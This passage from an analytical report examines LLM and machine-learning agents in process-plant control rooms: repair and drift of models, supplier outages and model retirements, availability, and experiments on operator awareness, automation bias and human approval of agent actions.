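The agencies' warning is strongest for cases in the table's right-hand column and top row, where a later notice would not arrive in time to help. In the polyethylene reactor that Rathwell described, for example, neither an LLM nor an operator could have responded fast enough. The suppliers' reply is strongest in the lower two rows, provided the operator gets a correct warning early enough.

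The hardest case is an action that needs approval when there is too little time to give it. A reversible holding action can sometimes provide enough time. One minute after the drum's alarm, when the level is 82%, an agent could raise the reflux from 80 to 116.6 kmol/h. The drum would then fill at 1 percentage point a minute instead of 2, and would overflow in 18 minutes instead of 9. Even if the operator rejected the agent's diagnosis and needed the full 12 minutes, the level would reach only 93%. The extra liquid would run down the column, so engineers would have to establish beforehand how much the column and the reflux pump could take, and for how long. A few lines of ordinary control logic could then take the holding action without waiting for an agent.

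## Can a faulty agent be diagnosed, replaced and returned to service?

An agent that has given quick, correct answers for months can still go wrong and need repair. Plants are well prepared for most repairs because they have spare transmitters, approved copies of the control software and staff who know both. A learned model is harder to repair because nobody can inspect it and find the broken part. If it runs on a supplier's computers, plant staff can't inspect it at all.

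### Four faults at one drum

Suppose four things go wrong at the reflux drum on four different days. The level transmitter, which sends the measured level to the DCS, freezes at 50%. A mistaken edit to the level controller's logic makes the controller close the distillate valve when the level rises. A trained model that estimates the distillate's purity between laboratory tests starts to read too high. An LLM agent hosted by a supplier starts reporting a stopped pump as the cause of every high level. The table lists who would probably do each repair step and what would show that the step had worked.

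| Step | Level transmitter | Controller logic | Purity model | Hosted LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Operator: level stays flat although the flows don't balance | Operator: valve moves the wrong way | Process engineer: estimates and laboratory results diverge | Operator: the pump keeps turning out to be running |
| Isolate it | Technician: controller no longer uses the reading | Operator: loop is in manual | Control engineer: no controller uses the estimate | Operator: agent is off and the log shows no new commands |
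| Fall back | Operator: flow meters and a gauge on the drum agree | Operator: level holds under manual control | Operator: extra samples confirm the purity | Operator: alarms and procedures cover the agent's tasks |
| Find the cause | Technician: fault recurs on the bench | Control engineer: comparison with the approved copy shows the edit | Data scientist: plant data no longer resemble the training data | Supplier: fault recurs in its own tests |
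| Correct it | Technician: spare is in place | Control engineer: approved copy is back | Data scientist: retrained model fits recent data | Supplier or plant engineer: new model or instructions are in place |
| Verify | Technician: known levels give the right readings | Control engineer: a simulated rise opens the valve | Data scientist: error is low on unseen data, old and new | Plant engineer: repeated runs of stored cases give correct answers |
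| Return to service | Operator: level agrees with the flows | Operator: level holds in automatic | Process engineer: estimates match new samples | Operator: advice proves right before the agent regains authority |

Plant staff can often replace a failed transmitter or restore control logic within a shift. Like an LLM agent, control logic is software, but an engineer can read it line by line, and the same input always gives the same output. Plant staff can do most of the steps needed to return a faulty LLM agent to service, but they usually need the supplier to find the cause.

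Their best contribution to that step is a good record. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to keep timestamped logs of an AI's inputs and outputs, under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Without a separate identity, the agent's setpoint change could look like the operator's. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, wants plants to log AI decisions as rigorously as they record changes to control systems. An entry for the drum's agent would need the readings, the full instructions, the model version, the answer and, once somebody has checked, the real cause. Without the real cause, an engineer can't count the agent's mistakes.

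The agencies also want operators to be able to disable AI features, under conditions that the plant and the supplier agree on. They tell plants to include ways of bypassing or replacing an AI in their existing safety and incident procedures. An operator who suspects at night that the agent is faulty can then switch it off without having to find somebody with the right password.

### When the plant changes and the model does not

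A model can become wrong without anything breaking. Suppose that deposits slowly narrow the distillate valve, so that after a year it has to open to 48% to pass the 73.2 kmol/h that it used to pass at 40%. The level controller compensates, and every instrument reads correctly. But a simple model that learned to estimate the flow from the valve opening now gives

$$73.2 \times \frac{48}{40} \approx 88 \text{ kmol/h}$$

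An agent that relies on this estimate will warn that the drum is emptying even though the level is steady. A technician who inspects the agent's computer will find nothing to repair.

Engineers call this drift. If *x* stands for the model's inputs and *y* for the quantity it estimates, drift means that their joint probability distribution is no longer the one the model learned from:

$$P_{\text{now}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{training}}(x,y)$$

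Data drift occurs when the inputs move into a range that was rare in the training data. Concept drift occurs when the same inputs come to correspond to different outputs, as with the valve. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists ageing equipment, changed settings, variable materials and degrading sensors among the causes of drift. Drift can be sudden or gradual, and it can recur, for example each time the valve fouls and a technician cleans it.

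*From drift to adaptation to the failed ML model* (Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues, 2026) studies drift using two small neural networks trained on January data from a 660 MW power station. The networks predict the pressure drop of flue gas across an air preheater from six temperatures and two oxygen readings. A network counted as failed once its average daily error had exceeded twice its original test error three times in a row. Both networks failed between 7 and 10 April. The interval between readings had also changed from ten minutes to eight, so changes in the plant may not fully explain the failures.

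Collecting the data to repair a network took far longer than the computing. Tuning and training the original networks had taken 15 to 19 minutes, but each update used the batch of data in which the network had failed and the batch before it, and each batch covered 5 or 8 days. The team compared three kinds of update on the rest of the April data.

| Network | Error with 5-day batches | Error with 8-day batches |
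|---|---|---|
| Original, on January test data | 0.0381 | 0.0385 |
| Whole network retrained | 0.0674 | 0.0384 |
| Only the last layer retrained | 0.0400 | 0.0537 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.0564 | 0.0652 |

Ashraf and colleagues conclude that the ensemble was best with 5-day batches, but in their results retraining only the last layer gave a smaller error. The best updates roughly restored the original accuracy. The worst left the error 77% higher than in January. Even that poor repair would have passed the test used to detect the failure, because the test's limit was twice the original error.

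The team could calculate the error every day because they had pressure-drop measurements, but many plants have to send samples to a laboratory to check a purity estimate. According to *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026), sampling, analysis and retraining may take hours or days, during which biased estimates can affect control and alarms. The paper proposes leaving the validated model unchanged and having an LLM-based layer adjust its estimates based on shift logs and maintenance records. This could shorten the wait, but the plant would then have a second model that might need repair.

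CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to set thresholds for reverting from AI to conventional systems, but do not say what the thresholds should be. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests retraining only after the error has exceeded a limit for several periods in a row, a rule much like the one at the power station. Waiting helps avoid retraining on noise. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) warns that models updated with noisy industrial data often learn random fluctuations instead of real changes.

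A three-day wait is tolerable if the model only informs people, but an agent that changes setpoints could do a lot of damage in that time. The drum would need another threshold that triggers fallback immediately, such as a 10-percentage-point gap between the agent's estimate of the level and the level calculated from the flow meters. A supplier's disclosure that its model can give improper advice could also trigger fallback before anything goes wrong at the plant.

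### A correction can change other answers

Suppose a data scientist retrains the flow model on data from last month, when the valve passed 73.2 kmol/h at 48% opening. The estimates are right again until a technician cleans the valve. The opening then returns to 40%, and the retrained model wrongly estimates the flow at 61 kmol/h, while the old model would now be correct.

Retraining a neural network on new data can make it worse at what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The same weights contribute to answers in many situations, so changing them to fit the new data can also change the earlier answers. Mixing old examples with new ones helps, as does giving the model the date of the last cleaning. A data scientist also has to test the retrained model on old operating conditions. Ashraf and colleagues report results for the rest of April, but not a new test on January's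 data.

Changing an LLM agent's prompt, the written instructions that accompany each request, can have side effects even though its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example from April 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to make its programming assistant less wordy by adding an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no decline, so Anthropic released the change on 16 April. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

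A control room could easily want a similar instruction, since operators have little time to read. Its engineers would struggle to detect so small a decline. Suppose that an agent diagnoses 90% of upsets correctly before a change and 87% after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, the engineers would need about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.87 \times 0.13)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}800$$

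independent test cases for each version. Replaying the same cases on both versions would reduce the number, but probably still leave it in the hundreds. The plant can afford that many only in simulation.

### Faults that only the supplier can find

A fault in the supplier's computers can make answers worse even when the model and prompt have not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests when it began on 5 August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic started deploying a fix on 4 September and finished on 18 September, 44 days after the fault began.

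Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so if control rooms had been using the model, one could have received a run of poor answers while another saw nothing unusual. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, so a plant with the same problem would have had to supply its own logs.

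Another of the faults came from an attempted fix. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for choosing words sometimes dropped the most probable one, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the software and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, which now sometimes produced completely wrong results. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the change on Sonnet 4 without reproducing the fault.

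A separate bug from spring 2026 would have been a particular problem in a control room. If a session with the programming assistant had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to save time. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later step, so the assistant lost its record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. The bug passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic regarded sessions idle for that long as unusual, but an agent that waits for process upsets may be idle for days. With such a bug, it would start losing that record just when the operator needed the agent.

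### Models with an end date

A plant can run a control system for decades, but suppliers withdraw hosted LLMs much sooner. The table compares the suppliers' published terms, using Anthropic's *Model deprecations* for the Claude models, OpenAI's list of November 2026, and Microsoft's rules of May 2026 for the models on its cloud service.

| Supplier | Notice | When the model retires |
|---|---|---|
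| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants; previews may get only 2 weeks | The standard service refuses requests; some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |
| Microsoft | Date fixed at launch, usually 18 months ahead; a reminder at least 60 days before | Standard deployments move to a newer model unless the customer opts out, in which case they stop working |

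OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to retire models faster for safety, security or compliance reasons, and Microsoft grants no extensions. If each model lasts 18 months, a control system that runs for 20 years would outlast about 13 models.

These dates already affect the evidence on agents in process plants. In the tests in *From Detection to Action*, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in 78 of 80 runs with faults. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut the model down on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, which is its term for specialised variants, rather than the six months it promises for generally available models, and its page gives no reason. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Luna may well be better, but the 78 successes are not evidence of how well it would perform. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data shut down with the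 original model.

Sixty days is also a short time for a plant to test a replacement. Anthropic gave notice on 23 November 2026 that it will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. A plant with one upset a week would have eight or nine in that time, far fewer than the 29 faultless trials needed to show a failure rate below one in ten. Its engineers would have to rely on stored and simulated cases.

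Microsoft's automatic upgrades avoid an outage but change the agent. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. After such an upgrade, operators could be using a different model that had not gone through management of change, unless the plant had opted out or tested the new model first.

Microsoft promises not to change a generally available model's weights until the model is retired, but engineers who keep the same model may still lose a setting they rely on. The version of Anthropic's programming interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature. Earlier versions reject only non-default values, and only for some newer models. Engineers who set the temperature to make answers more repeatable would have to remove the setting and repeat their tests before moving to the new version.

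A supplier may also have to withdraw a model without notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that it received an export-control order on 12 June 2026 and had to disable two new models for all customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced their return on 1 July, 19 days later. By then Fable 5 had a new safety filter that blocked harmless programming requests more often and passed blocked requests to an older model. A plant would have had to verify the agent again after the outage, even though the model's name was the same.

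Plants can avoid having a model withdrawn by running it on their own computers. Honeywell's Experion Cognition normally runs this way. The model then stays the same until somebody replaces it, but drift can still make it wrong, and the plant needs people who can repair it.

### One day in seven without the agent

The time that a repair takes determines how often operators must do without the agent. Engineers calculate availability as

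$$A = \frac{\text{time between failures}}{\text{time between failures} + \text{time to repair}}$$

For example, if the agent runs for 180 days between failures, an 8-hour repair (a third of a day) gives an availability of 180/180.33, or 99.8%. A 30-day repair gives 180/210, or 85.7%.

| Time to repair (illustrative, except the 19 days) | Availability | Time without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, as for a transmitter | 99.8% | 16 hours a year |
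| 19 days, as for the withdrawal of Fable 5 | 90.5% | 35 days a year |
| 30 days, for a new model and its tests | 85.7% | 52 days a year |

With a 30-day repair, operators would work without the agent about one day in seven. If the agent only saved steam, the plant would lose a seventh of the savings, which many owners would accept. But a plant that had reduced its crews because of the agent would still need enough people who could run the unit without it on those days.

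The formula also assumes that somebody notices the failure at once. If the agent gives bad advice for the first 10 of the 30 days, until someone switches it off, operators have no agent for 20 days out of 210 (9.5% of the time) and a faulty one for 10 (4.8%). For an agent that can change setpoints, those 10 days may matter more than the other 20.

### Can't the plant just go back to the old version?

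Suppliers and software engineers can fairly object to the 30-day repair time because they can restore the previous version of a program in minutes, whereas a technician needs hours to replace a transmitter. Restoring the old prompt removes a fault that the new one introduced. Operators also don't have to wait until somebody understands the cause, which is an advantage during an upset.

However, recovery time is counted from when the fault begins. The bug that made Anthropic's assistant forgetful lasted 15 days, from 26 March to 10 April 2026. Most of the delay came from noticing the problem and finding its source. The repair might have taken minutes if somebody had known on the first day which change to reverse.

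A rollback can also restore service without removing the cause. Anthropic's December 2024 workaround kept its service running for eight months while the deeper fault remained. At a plant, going back to a longer prompt might restore correct diagnoses, but operators would again get messages too long to read in time. Engineers should therefore treat the repair as unfinished after a rollback, or the next update may bring the fault back.

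Rolling back to an earlier model is usually the wrong remedy for drift. If the distillate valve has fouled, last month's model is also wrong, and a year-old model learned from an even cleaner valve. A rollback helps only if the plant has also returned to its earlier condition. After a withdrawal, there may be no earlier version to restore.

A plant can prepare for a model's withdrawal by keeping a standby, as it does for pumps. Its engineers would test a second model on the same stored cases and repeat the tests whenever the plant or either model changed. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, its other models kept working, so a customer with a tested alternative could have switched the same evening. A standby from a different supplier, or one running on the plant's own computers, would also cover an outage of the whole service.

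## Do operators still understand the plant, and can they take over?

An operator can switch off a faulty agent in a moment, but someone then has to control the reflux drum without it. Plans for dealing with bad advice, late answers and withdrawn models all end with the operator taking over. They work only if the operator still knows what the process is doing and has the skill to control it.

### What an operator has to know

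Psychologists call such knowledge situation awareness, and many follow Mica Endsley in dividing it into perception, understanding and projection. Suppose the drum's distillate pump has stopped and the level is rising by 2 points a minute. An operator who reads 60% on the display has perceived the level. Understanding means knowing that the level is rising because the pump has stopped, and projection means expecting an overflow in 20 minutes. An operator can perceive the level without understanding why it is rising.

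An agent can weaken this knowledge in several ways. An operator reading the agent's panel has less time to follow the trends. Operators also get less practice when the agent does the work, as Bainbridge argued. The agent may give no reasons for its actions, as with a reinforcement-learning controller, or give misleading ones. An LLM's reasons are more text from the same model and may not describe how it arrived at its advice. Kim's bearing tests suggest that if an operator types a mistaken suspicion, the model could even repeat it in what looks like an independent diagnosis.

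In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a simulated flight task to demonstrate automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Participants who had only the instruments did better at monitoring. Those with the computer missed events that it failed to report, and followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and other instruments that were always right. At the drum, the same bias might lead an operator to overlook a leak because the agent has not reported one, or to start the standby pump on the agent's recommendation while the flow meter shows that the first pump is still running.

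When automation stops, people who have been watching it are worse at taking over than people who have been doing the job themselves. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris studied it in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, which then failed. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended on how much control participants had kept, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive work.

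Neither experiment took place in a control room. A group of European researchers has since run one that comes much closer.

### Four versions of a control room

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment using a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The researchers, from Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and partner organisations, divided 92 volunteers into four groups of 23 and gave each group more support than the last.

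| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

The volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few doctoral students and professors, and their average age was 25. They watched a five-minute video and had 30 to 45 minutes of training, then sat at three screens with 80 possible alarms, some of them irrelevant. Everyone faced the same three faults in the same order, for 15 to 18 minutes each.

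In the first scenario, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails and nitrogen stops flowing in. The pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure falls, and in the worst case the tank implodes. The participant has to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow. In the second scenario, the main nitrogen supply fails. The participant switches to a backup that starts slowly, and reduces the pump's power in the meantime.

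The third scenario involves a flood of alarms. Cooling fails in the heat recovery section, and nobody can repair it from the control room. The participant has to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, by which time a field operator should have fixed the fault.

The results are spread over several papers. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz et al., 2025) compares all four groups, using data from 87 of the 92 participants. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas et al., 2024) reports what looks like a separate test of the AI, with 23 people who did not have it and 25 who did. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu et al., 2024) gives a total of 47 participants but lists the same group sizes, 23 and 25, which add up to 48.

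These are almost certainly groups 3 and 4 of the larger study. The columns in one of Mietkiewicz and colleagues' tables are labeled G3 and G4, and their statistical results for reaction times nearly match those for groups 3 and 4 in the four-group comparison. The papers therefore describe different aspects of one experiment, so their agreement is not replication. The group of 25 remains unexplained, since each group was supposed to have 23 people.

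### An adviser that engineers can inspect

The AI was not an LLM agent. Its main part was a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities and costs that the researchers built largely from the plant's physical equations. It detects a fault by looking for readings that do not belong together. For readings *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e<sub>n</sub>*, it calculates

$$\text{conflict} = \log\frac{P(e_1)\,P(e_2)\cdots P(e_n)}{P(e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n)}$$

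A result above zero means the readings are less likely to occur together than if they were unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nitrogen control is in automatic 95% of the time and the flow is low 5% of the time, but both occur together only 0.1% of the time. The conflict is then log(0.95 × 0.05 / 0.001), or about 3.9. The system reports a failed control valve if assuming that fault brings the figure below zero.

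It then predicts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and compares the possible actions. The expected utility of an action *a* is

$$EU(a) = \sum_j U(a, h_j)\,P(h_j \mid e)$$

where *h<sub>j</sub>* is a possible outcome, such as an implosion, and *U* is its value, with costly accidents counting heavily against it. In the first scenario, the best action is to switch to manual and set the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A reinforcement-learning agent narrows this to 5.6. The system uses that number only if it lies within the range from the influence diagram, which is a fixed check of the kind described earlier.

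The system shows the participant the fault, its possible consequences and a short list of steps, but the participant has to carry out the steps. This makes the system an advisory agent, and an unusually transparent one, because an engineer can trace why it flagged the valve. If even this system weakens operators' understanding, a less transparent one might well do so too.

### Quicker reactions, similar outcomes

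The AI's clearest benefit was speed. Reaction time here runs from the start of the fault to the participant's first control action, usually switching a valve to manual. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations, calculated from the published figures as

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with}}}{\sqrt{(s_{\text{without}}^2 + s_{\text{with}}^2)/2}}$$

where *M* is a group's mean and *s* its standard deviation. Psychologists commonly call 0.8 a large effect.

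| Scenario | Mean reaction without AI | Mean reaction with AI | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressure control fails | 276 s | 107 s | 1.7 |
| 2. Nitrogen supply fails | 267 s | 63 s | 2.5 |
| 3. Alarm flood | 190 s | 117 s | 0.8 |

In the first two scenarios, the AI group reacted about three minutes sooner. It also cleared the low-pressure alarm faster and had fewer alarms. At the drum, three minutes would be almost a third of the time available to respond. The gain in the third scenario was not statistically significant.

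Part of the AI group's advantage must come from warning rather than advice, because the AI detected faults early and the other group had to notice them. An ordinary alarm with a tighter limit might have provided some of the same advantage. Response times also varied a lot between individuals. In the first scenario, the AI group's times had a standard deviation of 131 seconds, larger than their mean, so some participants acted almost at once and others took several minutes.

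Success rates did not differ significantly between groups 3 and 4 in any scenario. Amazu and colleagues also looked for predictors of failure, and found that the number of alarms and the scenario were the most informative. Reaction time was not a useful predictor, although it was one of the measures the AI improved most.

They estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression.

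| Scenario and model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Bayesian network | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 2, Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| 3, Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| 3, logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The two models give different results for the alarm flood. People with the AI did worse than people with coloured alarms and paper procedures in the Bayesian network, but did best in the logistic regression. The regression uses a single coefficient for the group number, as if each extra kind of support helped by the same amount, so a steady rise from group 1 to group 4 is partly built into it. The Bayesian figures also need caution, because the gap between groups 3 and 4 amounts to about one person out of 21.

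Colouring the alarms by priority was the best-supported improvement in the flood. Group 2 failed significantly less often than group 1 and kept the reactor under control for longer. There were about thirty comparisons between those two groups, so a few significant results could be due to chance, but this improvement is consistent with decades of alarm practice.

Amazu and colleagues define response time in the flood as survival time, which ends with the participant's last action before the temperature climbs out of control, so a longer time is better. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report 788 seconds without the AI and 680 with it, and describe the AI group's shorter times as better performance. If they used the same definition, the AI group did worse, losing control almost two minutes earlier on average, though the difference was not quite significant.

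### Did the AI reduce workload and awareness?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI reduced workload at some cost to situation awareness. The case for lower workload is weak. After each scenario, participants completed the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. Only frustration fell significantly. The overall index did not, and neither did mental demand. If seven independent measures are tested at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is

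$$1 - 0.95^7 \approx 30\%$$

The team also cites a lower heart rate in the AI group, but the difference was of borderline significance and came from only 14 people without the AI and 17 with it.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured situation awareness in two ways. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rated their own grasp of events after each scenario, and the groups did not differ significantly. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), participants answered questions aloud during the scenario, usually in the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes. Researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the AI group scored significantly lower overall. The paper tabulates the statistical tests but not the scores, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

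One reading is that people with the AI understood less without noticing, which would be dangerous in a control room. But the questions were not the same for everyone. Amazu and colleagues list them in the 2024 design paper:

| Level | Question without AI, scenarios 1 and 2 | Question with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which of two alarms needs attention first, and why? | What is the AI system about? |
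| Understanding | Why has the low-pressure alarm sounded, and what will you do? | What was the suggestion on, and was it clear what to do and why? |
| Projection | What will now change in the system, and why? | The same |

In the first two rows, one group answered questions about the plant and the other about the AI, so the scores are hard to compare. The researchers who marked the answers must also have known which group each person was in. Since people with the AI usually acted within two minutes of the fault, many had already dealt with it when they answered the questions.

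The result for the projection question is more convincing because every participant got the same question. If the published scores follow the order of the questions, the projection score is the third, which was also significantly lower with the AI. Participants who had followed the advice were apparently less able to explain what their action would do. Operators need this level of awareness most when the agent stops, because their next decision depends on it.

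Eye-tracking gives some support. Abbas and colleagues found that people with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the written procedures. They also moved their eyes less and looked at each point for longer. The team interprets this as more focused attention, which could mean efficient work or a narrower view of the plant. They write in their abstract that the AI increased situation awareness, but their group comparison shows it was lower with the AI.

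Together, the results make a loss of awareness plausible, but they don't establish how large it is or whether it would hinder a takeover. Testing that would require switching off the AI in the middle of a scenario and comparing its users with people who had never had it. Group 4 was supposed to have the AI in all three scenarios.

### Will a human approver catch the agent's mistakes?

Many proposals for AI agents depend on an operator who approves each important action. In the earlier calculation of when a veto is worth having, *d* was the share of wrong actions that the operator stops. (It has nothing to do with the effect size in the table above.) That share is the product of two others: *q*, the share of proposals that the operator really checks against the plant, and *s*, the share of checked errors that the operator recognises. If a fraction *p* of proposals is wrong, the fraction of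 proposals that are wrong and go ahead is

$$p\,(1 - q\,s)$$

Automation bias lowers *q*, and lost skill lowers *s*, so a more accurate agent can make the operator worse at catching its errors. Suppose an agent is wrong in 10% of its proposals, and the operator checks 90% of the proposals and recognises 80% of the errors in those. Then 2.8 wrong actions go ahead per 100 proposals. If a new version is wrong only 1% of the time, but the operator now checks just 20% of proposals and still recognises 80% of the errors in them, the figure falls to 0.84. The plant is still safer, but wrong actions have fallen by only 70% while the agent's errors have fallen by 90%, because the operator now stops 16% of the errors instead of 72%.

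The formaldehyde experiment does not measure *d*, because Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested values as optimal and counted any departure from them as a participant error. This scoring suits a study of whether people can follow good advice, but it would also have counted a correct rejection of bad advice as an error.

The experiment does give some clues about *q*. Abbas and colleagues used eye-tracking recordings to pick out participants with different habits. One relied only on the AI's suggestion and another only on the written procedures. A third compared the two, as a good approver should, but recovered more slowly than a participant who trusted the AI, with more alarms and worse consequences. This compares single participants, so chance may explain the difference. But if the advice is always right, checking it can only add time, and any lesson participants took from such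 an experiment would be not to check.

In this small selection, people who knew the industry better preferred the procedures, while those with the least experience preferred the AI. If this holds more widely, the least experienced operators would be the least likely to look for errors and the least able to recognise them.

A plant could measure *d* in a simulator by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than one error in ten, the plant would need them to catch 29 wrong recommendations out of 29. The wrong recommendations would have to be rare, because people who expect mistakes check more carefully than they would at work. If one scenario in 20 contained an error, the test would require 580 scenarios. At 15 minutes each, that is 145 hours, or a little over seven hours for each of 20 operators. Many plants could manage this over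 a year or two.

Until a plant has such results, it should not count human approval as strong protection against the agent's errors, because an operator reviewing a proposal against a deadline will struggle to find its flaws.

### Can an agent make a novice into a veteran?

These results support part of Honeywell's claim that agents let less experienced operators run a plant with a veteran's knowledge. Most of the participants were novices, and with an hour's training and an AI, they recovered from simple faults much faster than similar novices who had no AI. *Analyzing Operator States* also cites a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and others, in which 32 graduate students used a program to choose the right procedure for abnormal events at a nuclear plant. They made 25% fewer errors and decided 25% faster.

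Neither study compared the novices with experienced operators, so the results don't show that novices matched them. In the first scenario, even the students with white alarms and paper procedures almost always succeeded, so the AI had little room to improve success rates and mainly saved time.

Experienced operators are most valuable in events like the alarm flood, where symptoms overlap and the operator cannot remove the cause. Under both statistical models, more than half of the AI-assisted students failed in this scenario. It was hard, and an experienced operator might also have failed, but on this evidence a plant could not staff a night shift with novices and rely on the AI to make up for their inexperience.

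Abbas and colleagues suggest either automating the response to the flood fully, because people could not follow the recommendations precisely enough, or letting people handle such events manually. The experiment cannot show which is better because it had no group in which the AI acted by itself. For this fault, more limited automation would be worth testing. A controller could hold the reactor temperature while the operator and the field crew dealt with the cause. If engineers had foreseen the fault, the controller would need only a fixed routine.

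The researchers acknowledge that working operators might respond differently. Experience could help them notice bad advice, or habit could make them slower to use good advice. The study lasted only one session, so it doesn't show how five years with an agent would affect a novice. The novice might learn faster from seeing a good diagnosis after every upset, or might never learn to diagnose.

### What could keep operators in the loop?

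**Explanations** are the obvious remedy when operators don't know why an agent acts. Among the AI's users, those who rated its explanations more highly also had better SPAM scores, and Abbas and colleagues conclude that understanding the AI increases situation awareness. The correlation only weakly supports this conclusion, because one SPAM question asked the same users whether the AI's suggestion was clear and why they should follow it. Someone who found the AI easy to understand would tend to do well on both measures, whether or not they understood the plant.

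A more useful explanation would point the operator to readings they can check. If the drum's agent reports that the distillate pump has stopped, it can include the flow reading that shows this and one observation that would disprove it, such as a normal discharge pressure. The operator can then check the diagnosis without having to judge how convincing the explanation sounds.

**Displays of uncertainty** could help operators decide which recommendations to check. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and marks 20 as doubtful, including 8 of the wrong ones. An operator who recognises 80% of the errors they check will stop 6.4 on average by checking only the doubtful recommendations, and 8 by checking all 100. At four minutes a check, the first approach takes 80 minutes and the second 400. The benefit disappears if the agent assigns high confidence to its wrong recommendations,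 so a plant would have to compare the stated probabilities with actual results before operators relied on them.

The influence diagram already contains probabilities of this kind. Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose using it for a "what if" display that would show operators the likely consequences of an action before they take it. This might improve projection, where the AI group did worse on the only question common to all participants. The display is still a proposal, and the team warns that too much extra information could overwhelm the operator.

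**Manual practice** follows directly from the out-of-the-loop experiment, in which people who kept more control lost less awareness. Mietkiewicz and colleagues similarly recommend that operators work through the ordinary procedures when there is time and use the AI when time is short. Practising the procedures is sensible, but relying on the AI when time is short fits their results less well, because the AI helped least in the alarm flood, when participants were under the most pressure. A plant that followed the advice would also have to define in advance which situations count as urgent, or operators would have to decide while the drum was filling.

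**Simulator training** can include events too dangerous to create on a real plant. Amazu and colleagues suggest that their experimental set-up could be used by companies for drills. In the most relevant drills, the agent would give wrong advice or be removed halfway through an upset. At the drum, for instance, the agent might raise the reflux to 96 kmol/h over a shift and then stop responding. The trainee would have to find out why the distillate flow was low before touching the valve. Such training should help, but the formaldehyde study cannot show by how much, because all its participants had roughly the same amount of training.

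Software could also detect signs that an operator is in difficulty. Amazu and colleagues prefer to use the control system's logs because operators may find eye-trackers and other wearable devices intrusive. In repeated tests, their Bayesian network identified on average about 18 of 23 failures and raised false warnings for three or four of 59 successes. Its accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 72% for predicting success every time.

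Those figures may overstate how well the method predicts failure, because the network used the total number of alarms in each scenario. An operator who is failing sets off more alarms, so the total partly reflects the failure it is used to predict. *Analyzing Operator States* describes a different model that updates every second and reached 95.8% accuracy in the alarm flood, in some cases well before the failure. Both studies used a few known faults and mostly student operators. In a real plant, a warning would also have to lead to something useful, such as a call to a colleague, because another alarm would add to the operator's overload.

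### Looking for evidence in accidents

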